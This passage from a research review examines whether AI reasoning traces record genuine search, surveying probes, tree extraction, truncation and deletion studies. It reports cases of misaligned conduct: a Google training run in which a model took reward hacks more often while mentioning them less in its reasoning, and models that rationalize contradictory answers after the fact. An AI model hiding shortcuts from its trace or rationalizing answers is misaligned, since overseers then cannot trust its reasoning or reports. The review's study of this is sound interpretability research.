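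The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked people about causes after the fact. They accepted that people know what they are attending to and can often report intermediate results, and that their own studies did not show that reports could never be accurate. Ericsson and Simon did not defend explanations given later. A think-aloud protocol is therefore fairly good evidence of which candidates somebody considered and in what order, but weaker evidence of where a candidate came from. The chess player could say that he was looking at a bishop capture, but probably not why that capture occurred to him first.

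### Which checks carry over to models

A reasoning trace resembles a think-aloud protocol. Both unfold during the work and contain proposals, judgments and returns to earlier ideas. But in Ericsson and Simon's account, speech reports thinking that would continue without it, whereas a language model's text is also an input to its later computation. Somebody who says "15" by mistake while thinking "13" can carry on with 13, but a language model that writes 15 will have 15 in its input from then on, even if its activations also hold the right number. The contrast is not absolute, since people make notes, and the Tower of Hanoi experiments show that having to give reasons can change how they think.

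Because of this difference, the comparison with silence has the opposite meaning for models. If people perform equally well with and without talking, this suggests that the talking has not disturbed the thinking it reports. But a model that performs equally well without its trace probably did not need the trace, or any search described in it, to reach the answer.

Ericsson and Simon's main reason for trusting concurrent speech does not apply to language models either. They reasoned that people put into words the contents of a small short-term store. A language model has no known equivalent, and its activations can carry a great deal of information that never appears in the text.

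Timing is a weaker guide to search in a model's trace than in a person's spoken thought. A trace comes before the answer, so it looks like a report made during the task. If the model had already settled on the answer internally, however, the trace is closer to the after-the-fact explanations that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted. Psychologists have also used the time between a person's steps, and even eye movements, to check their accounts of problem solving. Pauses cannot provide this check for a model, because it spends one forward pass of fixed depth on each token and cannot stop for longer over a difficult word. Researchers can instead examine the model's activations, a kind of evidence that the psychologists of the 1970s did not have.

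Psychologists' checks on coding are easy to apply to reasoning traces. A trace needs no transcription, and two coders can compare their graphs of it just as they would for speech. But agreement between coders shows only that the text describes a search clearly, and a good narration of a search that never happened would produce the same agreement.

The method of the stockings experiment also works on models. A researcher can change a detail of the question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether that detail appears in the trace. This is easier than with people, because the same model can answer both versions many times without remembering the other. If changing a detail changes the answer but the detail never appears in the trace, the trace is incomplete.

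The comparison with outsiders could be adapted too. A second model would receive the question and the first model's answer, and write the reasoning that might have led there. If this invented trace predicted the first model's behavior on altered questions as well as the real trace did, the researcher would have learned nothing special from the real one about how the model worked. The test is useful because a trace can sound like a person thinking aloud whatever produced it. Models learn from human writing, and DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 on human-looking reasoning. As with the original comparison, however, a tie would not show that the real trace was unfaithful, because two similar models may solve problems in similar ways.

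With an open-weight model, a researcher can also stop the trace at an evaluation, rewrite that evaluation, and let the model continue. The chess player decided about nine minutes in that the bishop capture was worth nothing and turned to other moves. Nobody could take him back to that moment, make him believe that the capture won a piece, and see what he considered next.

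## What the structure of a trace shows

The easiest evidence to collect about a trace is its text. If a trace openly records a search in the sense of the working definition, a reader who knows the problem should find four things in it:

1. Distinct candidates: the trace considers at least two options that really differ.
2. An evaluation attached to each: the reader can tell which candidate a judgment is about and what it rests on.
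3. A return to an identifiable earlier state: when the trace drops a line, the reader can tell where it resumes.
4. A choice that agrees with the evaluations: the trace pursues what it judged promising and drops what it judged hopeless.

The search for 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8 passes all four checks. It tries two opening moves, 8 × 4 and 8 ÷ 8. It drops the first because the 7 is unused, writes out the original four numbers when it goes back, and stops when only 24 is left. The checks are stricter than the definition, since a process can be search without backtracking or a second candidate.

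### Why "wait" passes none of them

The word "wait" doesn't name or judge a candidate, identify an earlier state, or provide anything for a later choice to agree with. The sentences after it may do all of this, but they would pass the checks just as well without the "wait". In DeepSeek's published excerpt, the model wrote "wait" three times and then proposed the same squaring as before.

Longer phrases can have the same problem. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) point out in *LinTree* that "let me try a different approach" usually leaves unclear which earlier state the model is returning to. After five failed attempts at a proof, it could mean a new method, a new case within the same method, or a return to the second attempt. Counting such phrases measures how often a model writes that it is changing approach, which it can easily learn to do from human writing.

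### Turning a trace into a tree

As with think-aloud transcripts, researchers have automated the work of turning traces into graphs. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReJump*, represent a trace in two layers. One is a tree of partial solutions, each attached to the partial solution it builds on. The other is the order in which the trace visits them, with each move labeled as calculation, verification or backtracking. For the search for 24, the order is:

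start → {7, 8, 32} → {7, 24} → start → {1, 4, 7} → {4, 6} → {24}

The third move is backtracking and the other five are calculation. Zeng and colleagues then compute six measures, which for this trace come out as follows:

- The solution count is the number of endpoints in the tree, including dead ends. Here it is 2.
- The jump distance is the average number of branches between one attempted solution and the next. From {7, 24} the path goes up two and down three, so it is 5.
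- The success rate is the share of attempted solutions that are correct, here one half.
- The verification rate is the share of moves that go back to check something, here 0.
- The overthinking rate is the share of attempts that come after the first correct one, also 0.
- The forgetting rate is the share of traces, across a whole set of problems, that calculate their way to the same endpoint twice. This trace does not.

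These numbers don't include the remark that the 7 is unused, which is the reason for turning back. In ReJump, verification means returning to an earlier point to check it, and the label doesn't record the result of the check. The method can therefore show candidates and returns, but not whether the choices agree with the evaluations.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, does the extraction. To test it, Zeng and colleagues made 82 trees with known properties, had Gemini write a trace for each, corrected the traces by hand, and ran the extractor on them. They scored each extracted tree T′ against the original T by edit distance, counting only insertions and deletions:

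similarity = 1 − edits(T, T′) / (size of the larger tree)

The average was 0.94. These traces were written to fit a tree, so extraction is probably harder on real ones. Human judges accepted about 80% of the extractions from real traces by two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, working on competition mathematics.

*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different procedure. A language model first summarizes the trace as a numbered list of steps. The paper's tool then splits the text at cues such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". The language model matches each segment to one or more steps and labels it as continuing, exploring, backtracking or verifying. If a segment goes no deeper than the one before, the tool attaches it to the most recent point one step higher up.

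This rule always attaches a new branch somewhere, whether or not the trace identifies a state. So a tree built this way is no evidence that the trace passes the check on returns. It is also poor evidence that "wait" marks a real change of direction, because the tool used that word to help choose where to cut the text.

### What the shape of the tree predicts

Both groups tested whether their trees predict correct answers. Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier on the six measures, using traces from five reasoning models. The classifier was right 80% of the time on the game of 24, compared with 68% for always guessing the more common outcome. It was right 92% of the time on the mathematics problems, compared with 69%.

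We can learn little about structure from the second result, because most of the classifier's predictive power came from the success rate, which requires knowing which attempts were correct. Zeng and colleagues ran a better test that needs no answer key. They generated three responses to each game of 24 and picked the one with the largest jump distance. QwQ-32B's accuracy was 82% with this method and 76% with a majority vote, and another model showed a similar gain. On this game, at least, traces that moved between distant candidates were more likely to succeed.

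Jiang and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50%. Trace length alone predicted correctness 67% to 72% of the time, depending on the model. Adding the trees improved accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, but by almost nothing for DeepSeek-R1 on programming problems. Both too much and too little branching were associated with errors.

But predicting success is a different task from detecting search. Jiang and colleagues found well-structured traces that ended in wrong answers because the model had misread the problem or miscalculated. They also found correct answers after guesswork.

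The shape of a tree also reflects the model's training. One 32-billion-parameter model had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the same method distinguished it from Grok 3 Mini 93% of the time but from R1 only 68% of the time. When Zeng and colleagues put a few of R1's traces in the prompts of two ordinary language models, the models' pattern of calculating, verifying and backtracking grew more like R1's with each example, but their accuracy on the mathematics problems did not consistently improve.

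### Training on searches of the wrong maze

*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes a trace's "reasoning tokens", the symbols the model computes with, from its "reasoning text", the same symbols as an English reader understands them. The four checks apply to the reasoning text. Using a notation with only one possible reading helps show whether a model's success depends on what the text means.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on records of A*, a classical search algorithm, solving mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. A* scores each cell on its frontier by adding the steps taken so far to an estimate of the distance left, then explores the cell with the lowest total. Every line of the record gives a cell's coordinates and both numbers. Such a record passes all four checks because the cells are candidates, the numbers are their evaluations,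 the starting point of each new exploration is identified, and the lowest total determines which cell is explored next.

Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the records and trained a second group of models on the same mazes and correct routes, each paired with the record of a search through a different maze. On one type of maze, models trained on routes alone solved 10% of new problems, those trained on matching records solved 80%, and those trained on mismatched records solved 83%. On a second type, models trained on mismatched records solved 89%, compared with 56% for those trained on matching records. The models trained on mismatched records never produced a trace that was a valid search of the maze they were solving.

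A reader who compared those traces with the maze would soon notice the mismatch, since a trace might, for example, explore a cell that is a wall. Readers therefore need to apply the checks while looking at the problem. The experiment also found that the format of a search helped even when its content didn't match the problem. This weakens a common argument for taking traces at face value, that the search must be what helps because models do better when they write one out. The result fits the view of Kambhampati, who worked on the study, that a trace can help whatever its words mean.

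The models trained on matching records could still have been using the traces they produced. Valmeekam and colleagues say that traces can have meaning but need not. Even for these models, though, the link between valid traces and correct routes was loose. Further training with reinforcement learning raised the share of correct routes on the second type of maze from 56% to 89%, but the share of those routes with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. The validity test looked for errors such as exploring a wall or a cell not yet reached, but not for exploring one cell while another had a better score, so a trace could pass even if its choices didn't follow its own scores.

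### Marking where each branch starts

Kang and colleagues found a case where structure mattered. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on three puzzles: restacking blocks, crossing a grid with obstacles, and Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained it first on records of searches, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded valid, short searches with correct solutions.

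Kang and colleagues compared two versions of the records with an ordinary search program. In one version, each line gave an action and the resulting state. In the other, each line also gave the number of the state in which the action started, so a reader could reconstruct the whole tree from the text. The search program used scores from the same language model, which saw only the current state, the possible action and the goal.

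| Method | Blocks | Grid | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search program with learned scores | 99.8% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Written search, starting states unmarked | 97.3% | 94.9% | 85.9% |
| Written search, starting states marked | 100% | 100% | 89.6% |

The model with unmarked records solved fewer puzzles than the program, in slightly fewer steps, even though it could draw on the whole history of its search. With the starting states marked, it solved more puzzles in fewer steps. It still did worse than the program at Sokoban, where the program had the advantage of exact rules for working out each new state. When Kang and colleagues prevented the model from making illegal moves, it solved 98.9%.

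On the grid, the marks added no information. If a line records that a move to the left led to row 6, column 5, the move must have started in column 6. The model could have worked this out, but it did better when the marks supplied it. In 71% of the Sokoban puzzles that the unmarked model failed, its trace reached a solution, but the model then gave a wrong plan. With marks, this share fell to 45%.

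An identifiable return therefore seems to help the model as well as the reader. The result also limits what can be concluded from the shuffled mazes, because here changing what the trace recorded did change performance. Training may explain the difference, since Kang and colleagues gave no reward for an invalid trace. They tested one small model on three puzzles in a special notation, and larger models may be better at tracking unmarked branches.

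### Correct sums and wrong verdicts

A trace can contain candidates, evaluations and returns, and the choice among the candidates can still be wrong. Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, studied puzzles in which symbols stand for digits in a set of equations. The solver must work out the digits, the arithmetic operations, and whether the numbers read forward or backward. A backtracking search program solved about 71% of the puzzles. Patel turned searches of this kind into step-by-step text and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on it. Across eleven designs for the text, the model's accuracy stayed between 1% and 7%.

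To find out why, Patel checked 7,566 lines from 100 of the model's traces. The arithmetic was right on 97% to 100% of the elimination lines. But the verdict, such as dropping a candidate, followed from that arithmetic only 16% to 57% of the time, depending on the type of line. In one case, the model needed a product ending in 4. It correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4 but concluded on the same line that "none matches".

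Patel attributes this to the training text, where the phrase always came after evidence that supported it. The model learned to write the phrase at that point in a line, but not to make it depend on the evidence. A reader who looked only for candidates and calculations would mistake the line for careful elimination. Other traces failed the check on distinct candidates. In one version of the experiment, 69% of them repeated an earlier attempt exactly.

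Patel then gave the model the cipher key, so that it could work through each puzzle without searching. Accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 0.03 to 0.57. Revealing half of the key barely helped. The winner of the competition that supplied the puzzles had also avoided the search, by training a model to memorize a catalog of 4,205 entries, recall candidates from it, and check them in the trace. Patel concludes that distillation transfers memorization and verification but not search.

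The experiment with the key shows that the model could do much of the remaining work, but it doesn't isolate search completely, because a puzzle with a known key is also easier in other ways. The conclusion is also broader than the evidence, since Gandhi and colleagues and Kang and colleagues had both trained models on search records with some success. On a different task in Patel's study, applying rules for changing strings of bits, training on the model's own successful traces raised accuracy from 0.53 to 0.68, while training on Patel's handwritten traces left it at about 0.05.

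"Search" also has a narrow meaning here. Patel's model failed to learn to build up a solution by making assumptions, tracking their consequences and undoing them. A model that recalls several candidates, tests each one and keeps the one that fits is still searching under the working definition, because generating and testing counts as search.

### When a candidate disappears from the text

Training can also remove structure from a trace. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. In reward hacking, a model gets a good score by exploiting how its work is graded instead of doing the task.

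Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not produce a released model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that penalizing the reasoning caused the model to mention hacks less often. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

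The later traces more often gave no sign of a shortcut that the model then took. The model may have weighed the shortcut in its activations or taken it out of habit, and the figures don't distinguish between these. Google could detect the omission only by comparing the traces with the solutions.

### What a pass and a failure establish

A trace that passes all four checks may still be narration, because a model that already has the solution for 24 could write the false start with 8 × 4 before presenting that solution.

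A failure can be more informative, depending on the check. If a trace contains only one candidate or an unclear return, the model may have done the rest of the search without writing it down. But if the model writes that a candidate works and drops it anyway, that written finding did not decide the step. Patel's line about 6 × 4 is an example, and seeing this required no experiment on the model.

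## Whether the answer was settled before the reasoning was written

In a genuine search, the answer should be undecided when the trace begins and become fixed as the model evaluates candidates. In the earlier example of finding two numbers that add up to 13 and multiply to 36, 4 and 9 should become the model's likely answer only after it rejects 3 and 12. If the model was already certain to answer 4 and 9 before the trace began, rejecting 3 and 12 had no effect on the answer.

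To tell these cases apart, researchers have to find out, partway through a trace, which answer the model is heading for.

### Three ways to read an unfinished trace

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used three methods to predict a model's final answer from the opening part of its trace.

A probe is a small classifier that reads information from a network's activations. Boppana and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions and recorded its activations at every token, along with its final choice. They then trained a probe to predict that choice, whether or not it was correct, from the activations up to a random point in the trace. On a new question, the probe gives a probability for each option at every point. In one comparison, a probe that saw a single token's activations predicted the model's choice 32% of the time, barely above guessing. A probe that could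 combine the activations of all the tokens so far did so 88% of the time. The model's final choice therefore seems to be readable at some tokens and not at others.

Forced answering, which Yu and colleagues also used, needs no training. The researcher cuts the trace off, inserts the end-of-reasoning marker and the start of an answer, and reads the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as its next token. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) had already used this method to look for reasoning written after the conclusion was fixed.

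The third method uses only the text. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acts as a monitor by reading the same partial trace and predicting which option the first model will choose. It is instructed not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text doesn't yet lean toward any option.

If the probe or the forced answer matches the final answer long before the monitor can, the activations contain information about the answer that the text does not. Boppana and colleagues call a trace performative when the model keeps deliberating in text after it has become internally confident in its answer.

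### Recall questions and harder ones

Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion. They used two sets of questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, which cover 57 subjects, and many of its questions mainly require recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

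On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. To measure the difference, the researchers divided the traces into twentieths and compared how fast the accuracy of two methods was rising in each part:

performativity rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

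They did the same with forced answers in place of the probe.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate of 0.417 is a difference between two slopes, not the share of traces that were performative. Suppose the probe's accuracy rose steadily from 0.85 to 0.95 over the trace while the monitor's rose from 0.40 to 0.95. If the length of the trace is counted as 1, the slopes would be 0.10 and 0.55, and the rate would be 0.45. If the probe stayed ahead of the monitor by the same wide margin throughout, the rate would be zero, even though the text would lag behind the activations to the end.

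The contrast between the two sets of questions is very large for R1 but smaller for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond is still more than half its rate on MMLU. The monitor's instructions also lower its accuracy at the start, because they make it treat a review of the options as neutral and prefer "N/A" to an early guess. A careful person who suspected the answer was B but went through every option first would produce the same gap.

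Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Smaller models trained on R1's outputs had answers that were harder to predict early in the trace. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe began near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A smaller model may have to work out an answer that R1 can recall from memory.

### Turning points in confident traces

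The relation between text and activations differed greatly between two of R1's traces on MMLU. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in one option was above 90% from the start and did not change. When asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, R1 first leaned toward the result Python 2 would give, and the probe's confidence in that option reached 90%. At step 38, R1 began to discuss the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

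To test whether turning points are usually like the second case, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step that contained backtracking, an expression of sudden realization or a reconsideration. They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. On MMLU, 215 of R1's 522 traces met this criterion. R1's confident traces had 0.020 turning points per step, and its other traces had 0.045. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096.

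According to the abstract, turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief, but the difference in R1 was only about twofold. Traces in which the probe's confidence stayed high throughout still had a turning point about every 50 steps, compared with every 22 steps in the others. R1's overall rate of 0.038 per step implies that roughly one turning point in seven came from these confident traces. The comparison group is also broader than the abstract suggests, because it includes traces in which confidence started below 90% and simply rose.

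If a turning point reflects a change of mind, it should appear near a shift in the probe's prediction. Boppana and colleagues counted a shift whenever the probability of the leading option changed by 20% from one step to the next, and looked for turning points within ten steps. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as elsewhere. This was not the case on GPQA-Diamond, and GPT-OSS showed different patterns. The results also depended on the window and the threshold. Turning points are therefore a modest sign that a model was uncertain at some stage, but they don't reliably mark when its answer changed.

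### Traces that start without an answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced the model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning on problems in mathematics, logic and science. To focus on traces that the model needed, they dropped a trace if the model could answer correctly without it, or if the model's confidence rose by less than 0.5 over the trace.

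Let p_0 be the model's confidence in its answer with no trace, p_i its confidence after sentence i, and p_n its confidence after the whole trace. The threshold for having a guess lies halfway between the first and the last:

τ = p_0 + ½(p_n − p_0)

If confidence starts at 0.2 and ends at 0.9, the threshold is 0.55. The model has no guess below this threshold, and above it has either its final answer or a "mid-guess", a different answer that it later gives up.

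Confidence usually rose in one jump. With gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of GPT-OSS, the largest increase from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call this sentence the commitment boundary. The boundary came 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma 4's traces and 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's, depending on the problems. Many traces passed through one or more mid-guesses before the boundary. The answer hardly changed after it, although the rest of the trace often still included hedging and rechecking.

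These traces fit the timing criterion well only before the boundary, where the model holds one answer with some confidence and then replaces it. A single trace could therefore contain a search followed by narration. Scalena and colleagues caution that asking the model for an answer pushes it to commit to one it might otherwise have kept considering. Because they left out problems the model could answer immediately, their results don't show how common performative traces are in general.

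### Choices that come before the first word

Some choices are predictable before the model has written anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model would call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They recorded the activations of two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, just before the first token of the trace, and trained a simple probe to predict the choice. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored above 0.90 for both models on both sets of requests. Its score dipped early in the trace, about 5% of the way through, and was close to 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the trace more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the choice changed or the early prediction was wrong.

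Esakkiraja and colleagues then tested whether the early signal affects the choice. They took the average activations before tool calls, subtracted the average before other replies to get a direction v, and added a multiple of it to the model's activations h:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model toward a tool call and a negative one pushes it away. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the requests and whether the push was toward or away from a tool call. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated task reversed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool was a volume control. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music, but under steering it produced reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100.

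The steering shows that the direction influences the choice and that a model can write reasons for a choice imposed on it. It doesn't show that the choice was fixed in advance, because the steering continued while the model wrote its trace.

Cox and colleagues also used probes to predict the answer before the trace was written, testing small models on two-option questions. The probes scored at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where writing a trace helped most. On gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, the probes did worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any more answers than a random push did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the trace.

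A probe can also score well by detecting features of the question that predict the answer. For example, a model won't call a tool if the request includes none, so a probe could predict this by detecting the empty tool list. Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only text helps check for this. *Why2Speak* (2026) made this comparison for a model's choice between acting and abstaining. The text-only classifier scored 0.631. The probe did not score statistically better than that through three-quarters of the reasoning, but reached 0.976 at the end, so there was no sign of an early decision in this case.

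### Opposite questions with the same answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found signs of post-hoc rationalization without adding hints to the question, editing the trace or steering the model. They generated 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions in which one question reverses the other, so the correct answer to exactly one of them is yes.

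One pair of questions was whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200. Its reasoning correctly placed the river in India, in the northern hemisphere, and the salt flat in Argentina, in the southern. But it also answered no to the second question 126 times out of 200. In one of those traces, the reason given was that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any practical sense.

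Arcuschin and colleagues asked 15 leading models of the time every question ten times. They counted a pair of questions only if a model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general lean toward yes or no on that type of question. The rate was 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on.

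The wording of a question may instead affect which facts the model recalls, in which case the reasons would come before the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues raise this possibility but think rationalization is more likely. Models sometimes kept their facts the same for one version of a question and altered them for the other, and probes could partly detect the lean toward yes or no before the reasoning began. The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but the test detects rationalization only when it produces a contradiction, so a model that settled on correct answers first and then argued for them would pass.

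### Search in the activations

An answer that exists before the trace could itself have come from a search that the text doesn't record. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, looked for such a search in Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can compute for longer without writing more. It does this by sending its activations through the same block of layers repeatedly. If R is the repeated block, C the final layers, and h_i the activations after i rounds, then the model's probabilities for the next token after that round are

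h_i = R(h_{i−1}), p_i = softmax(C(h_i))

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. During training the number of rounds varied, so p_i is what the model would really output if it stopped at round i.

Cui and Ye followed these probabilities for 30 rounds on 260 questions with four options. The options usually started out about equal, and then one took the lead. When asked how starfish are classified, the model first favored fish and later switched to echinoderm, the right answer. Cui and Ye define backtracking as one option leading for at least three rounds before a different one leads for at least three and becomes the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of these switches, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, and 52% of the switches ended on the right answer.

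The model also took longer when the choice was harder. According to the abstract, replacing plausible wrong options with implausible ones shortened exploration by 54%. According to the body of the paper, however, the model took 54% more rounds with plausible options, which means exploration was about 35% shorter with implausible ones (1 − 1/1.54 ≈ 0.35).

These results suggest, but do not prove, that search can occur without text. A change in the leading answer shows that the model's preference changed, but not that it evaluated "fish" and rejected it. The same curve could arise if the model just adds up fast-acting word associations and slower-acting, more specific knowledge. Most language models also lack Huginn-0125's loop, although they can carry activations forward from token to token. An answer that is fixed before the first word is evidence only against search in the text, because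 the model may have searched earlier in its activations.

### When a readable answer is not a settled one

When a probe finds an answer in a model's activations, the model may not have decided on that answer. A model that compares options has to name them, and just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained two sets of probes at the same positions. One set predicted the option the model was about to mention, and the other predicted its final answer. They chose points just before a trace first mentioned a wrong option, in traces that ended with the right answer. On an artificial puzzle with the model Qwen3.5-4B, the first set was right 97% of the time and the second 22%, when chance was 19%.

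But Han and colleagues found the opposite on MMLU questions with another model, Qwen3-8B, and a probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. The final answer was much easier to predict than the next option mentioned, and it was predictable before the trace had referred to any option. The model, task and type of probe all differed between the two experiments, so the reason for the reversal is unknown. The puzzle result therefore doesn't explain away the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found on MMLU, but it is a good reason to run both kinds of probe.

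Forced answers have a different weakness. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, interrupted versions of a seven-billion-parameter model after each step of long additions. An answer counted as settled from the first step after which every forced answer was correct:

k* = min{k : A_j = 1 for every j ≥ k}

Here A_j is 1 if the forced answer at step j is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the results are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the model gives the right answer at first but does not settle on it until step 4. Dalton found many traces with this pattern. The models could often answer correctly before writing anything, did worse in the middle, and recovered near the end. Halfway through, no more than 18.8% of traces in any group had settled.

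Dalton does not conclude that the models lost the answer. When a trace breaks off in the middle of an addition, the text so far can make a partial result the most likely output. This might also explain some of the mid-trace guesses that Scalena and colleagues found. A model forced to answer could repeat a number it has just written, even if that number was never a candidate.

A more direct test is to sample many continuations from the same point and count the final answers. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) tracked how the likelihood of each final answer changed as GPT-3.5 wrote, and found single tokens after which one answer suddenly became much more likely. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) also defines commitment by the model's own continuation probabilities, a stricter standard than a successful probe. Even by this standard, models settled on an answer before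 it appeared in the text.

### Checking a first guess

An answer that forms late is not proof of search, because routine calculation produces the same pattern. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small Qwen models after each step of grade-school math problems. Of the problems they eventually got right, they could answer fewer than 5% after the first step, and accuracy rose gradually after that. The models evidently had work left to do after the first step, but that work could have been routine calculation, such as repeated subtraction, which involves no search.

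A model can form its answer early and still be searching. Suppose it thinks of 4 and 9 immediately, checks them and stops. This was still search if a wrong sum would have made it try another pair, even though a probe would have shown high confidence throughout. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives another reason not to equate an unchanged answer with unfaithful reasoning. When the model's initial belief was strong, its answers were mostly the same with and without a trace, but unfaithful traces were more common when that belief was weak.

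Checking a good guess rarely changes the answer. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1's traces on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. We would expect this if the remaining reasoning was only for show, but also if R1 was checking guesses that were nearly always right.

If the model's first guess is wrong, a real check should overturn it more often than it would overturn a right one, as happened with the Python question. A rationalization should support the wrong guess, as Gemini's argument about continents seems to have done. Models rarely make confident wrong guesses on easy questions, so a researcher may have to create the error by changing what the model has written to tell the two apart.

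## Whether the written steps change the answer

If a model finds its answer by searching in its trace, the answer should depend on the trace's content. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing this by changing a step that should affect the solution and checking whether the output changes predictably. If a researcher garbles a trace and the answer changes, the text had some effect, but this can be evidence of search only if the new answer follows from the altered text.

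### What each intervention holds fixed

In the earlier trace that makes 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8, the model gives up on 8 × 4 and succeeds with 8 ÷ 8.

*Truncating* this trace, as in forced answering, leaves the text before the cut unchanged but removes both the later text and the forward passes that would have produced it.

Deleting a single step leaves all the others in place, including later ones that the model wrote with the deleted step in its context. If a researcher deletes 8 × 4 = 32, the next line, 32 − 8 = 24, still contains the 32.

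*Corrupting* a step means replacing it with a false one, such as 7 − 1 = 5 instead of 7 − 1 = 6. If the later steps stay, they contradict the false step and still lead to the right answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore cuts everything after the corrupted step. Other experiments let the model write the rest, which gives it a chance to correct the error.

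Paraphrasing is a useful control because it changes the words but keeps the meaning, so the answer should stay the same. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses a harmless "placebo" edit alongside the edit that changes a value, to check that editing alone does not change the answer. It also scores every trace, whereas many experimenters keep only traces that ended in a correct answer, so their results may not carry over to the problems a model gets wrong.

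*Resampling* removes a step and everything after it, then has the model write many new continuations from the unchanged earlier text. The continuations are the model's own, but they can restate the removed step immediately.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used deletion to test 16 models, including several whose weights are not public. They asked each model to reason step by step, then gave the question back to it with parts of its own reasoning. *Necessity* is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. *Sufficiency* is the share of steps that recover the original answer when the model sees only that step and the question. The two combine into one score:

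score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If removing two of six steps changes the answer and one of the six is enough alone, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28. A score near 0 means the answer hardly depends on any particular step. Basu and Chakraborty call this decorative reasoning if the trace also barely improves accuracy. The table gives necessity, sufficiency and score, in that order, for judging whether film reviews are positive and for grade-school math.

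| Model | Film reviews | Math |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1%, 98.2%, 0.000 | 8.8%, 80.3%, 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8%, 91.4%, 0.013 | 4.8%, 88.7%, 0.005 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8%, 96.7%, 0.004 | 3.6%, 93.4%, 0.002 |
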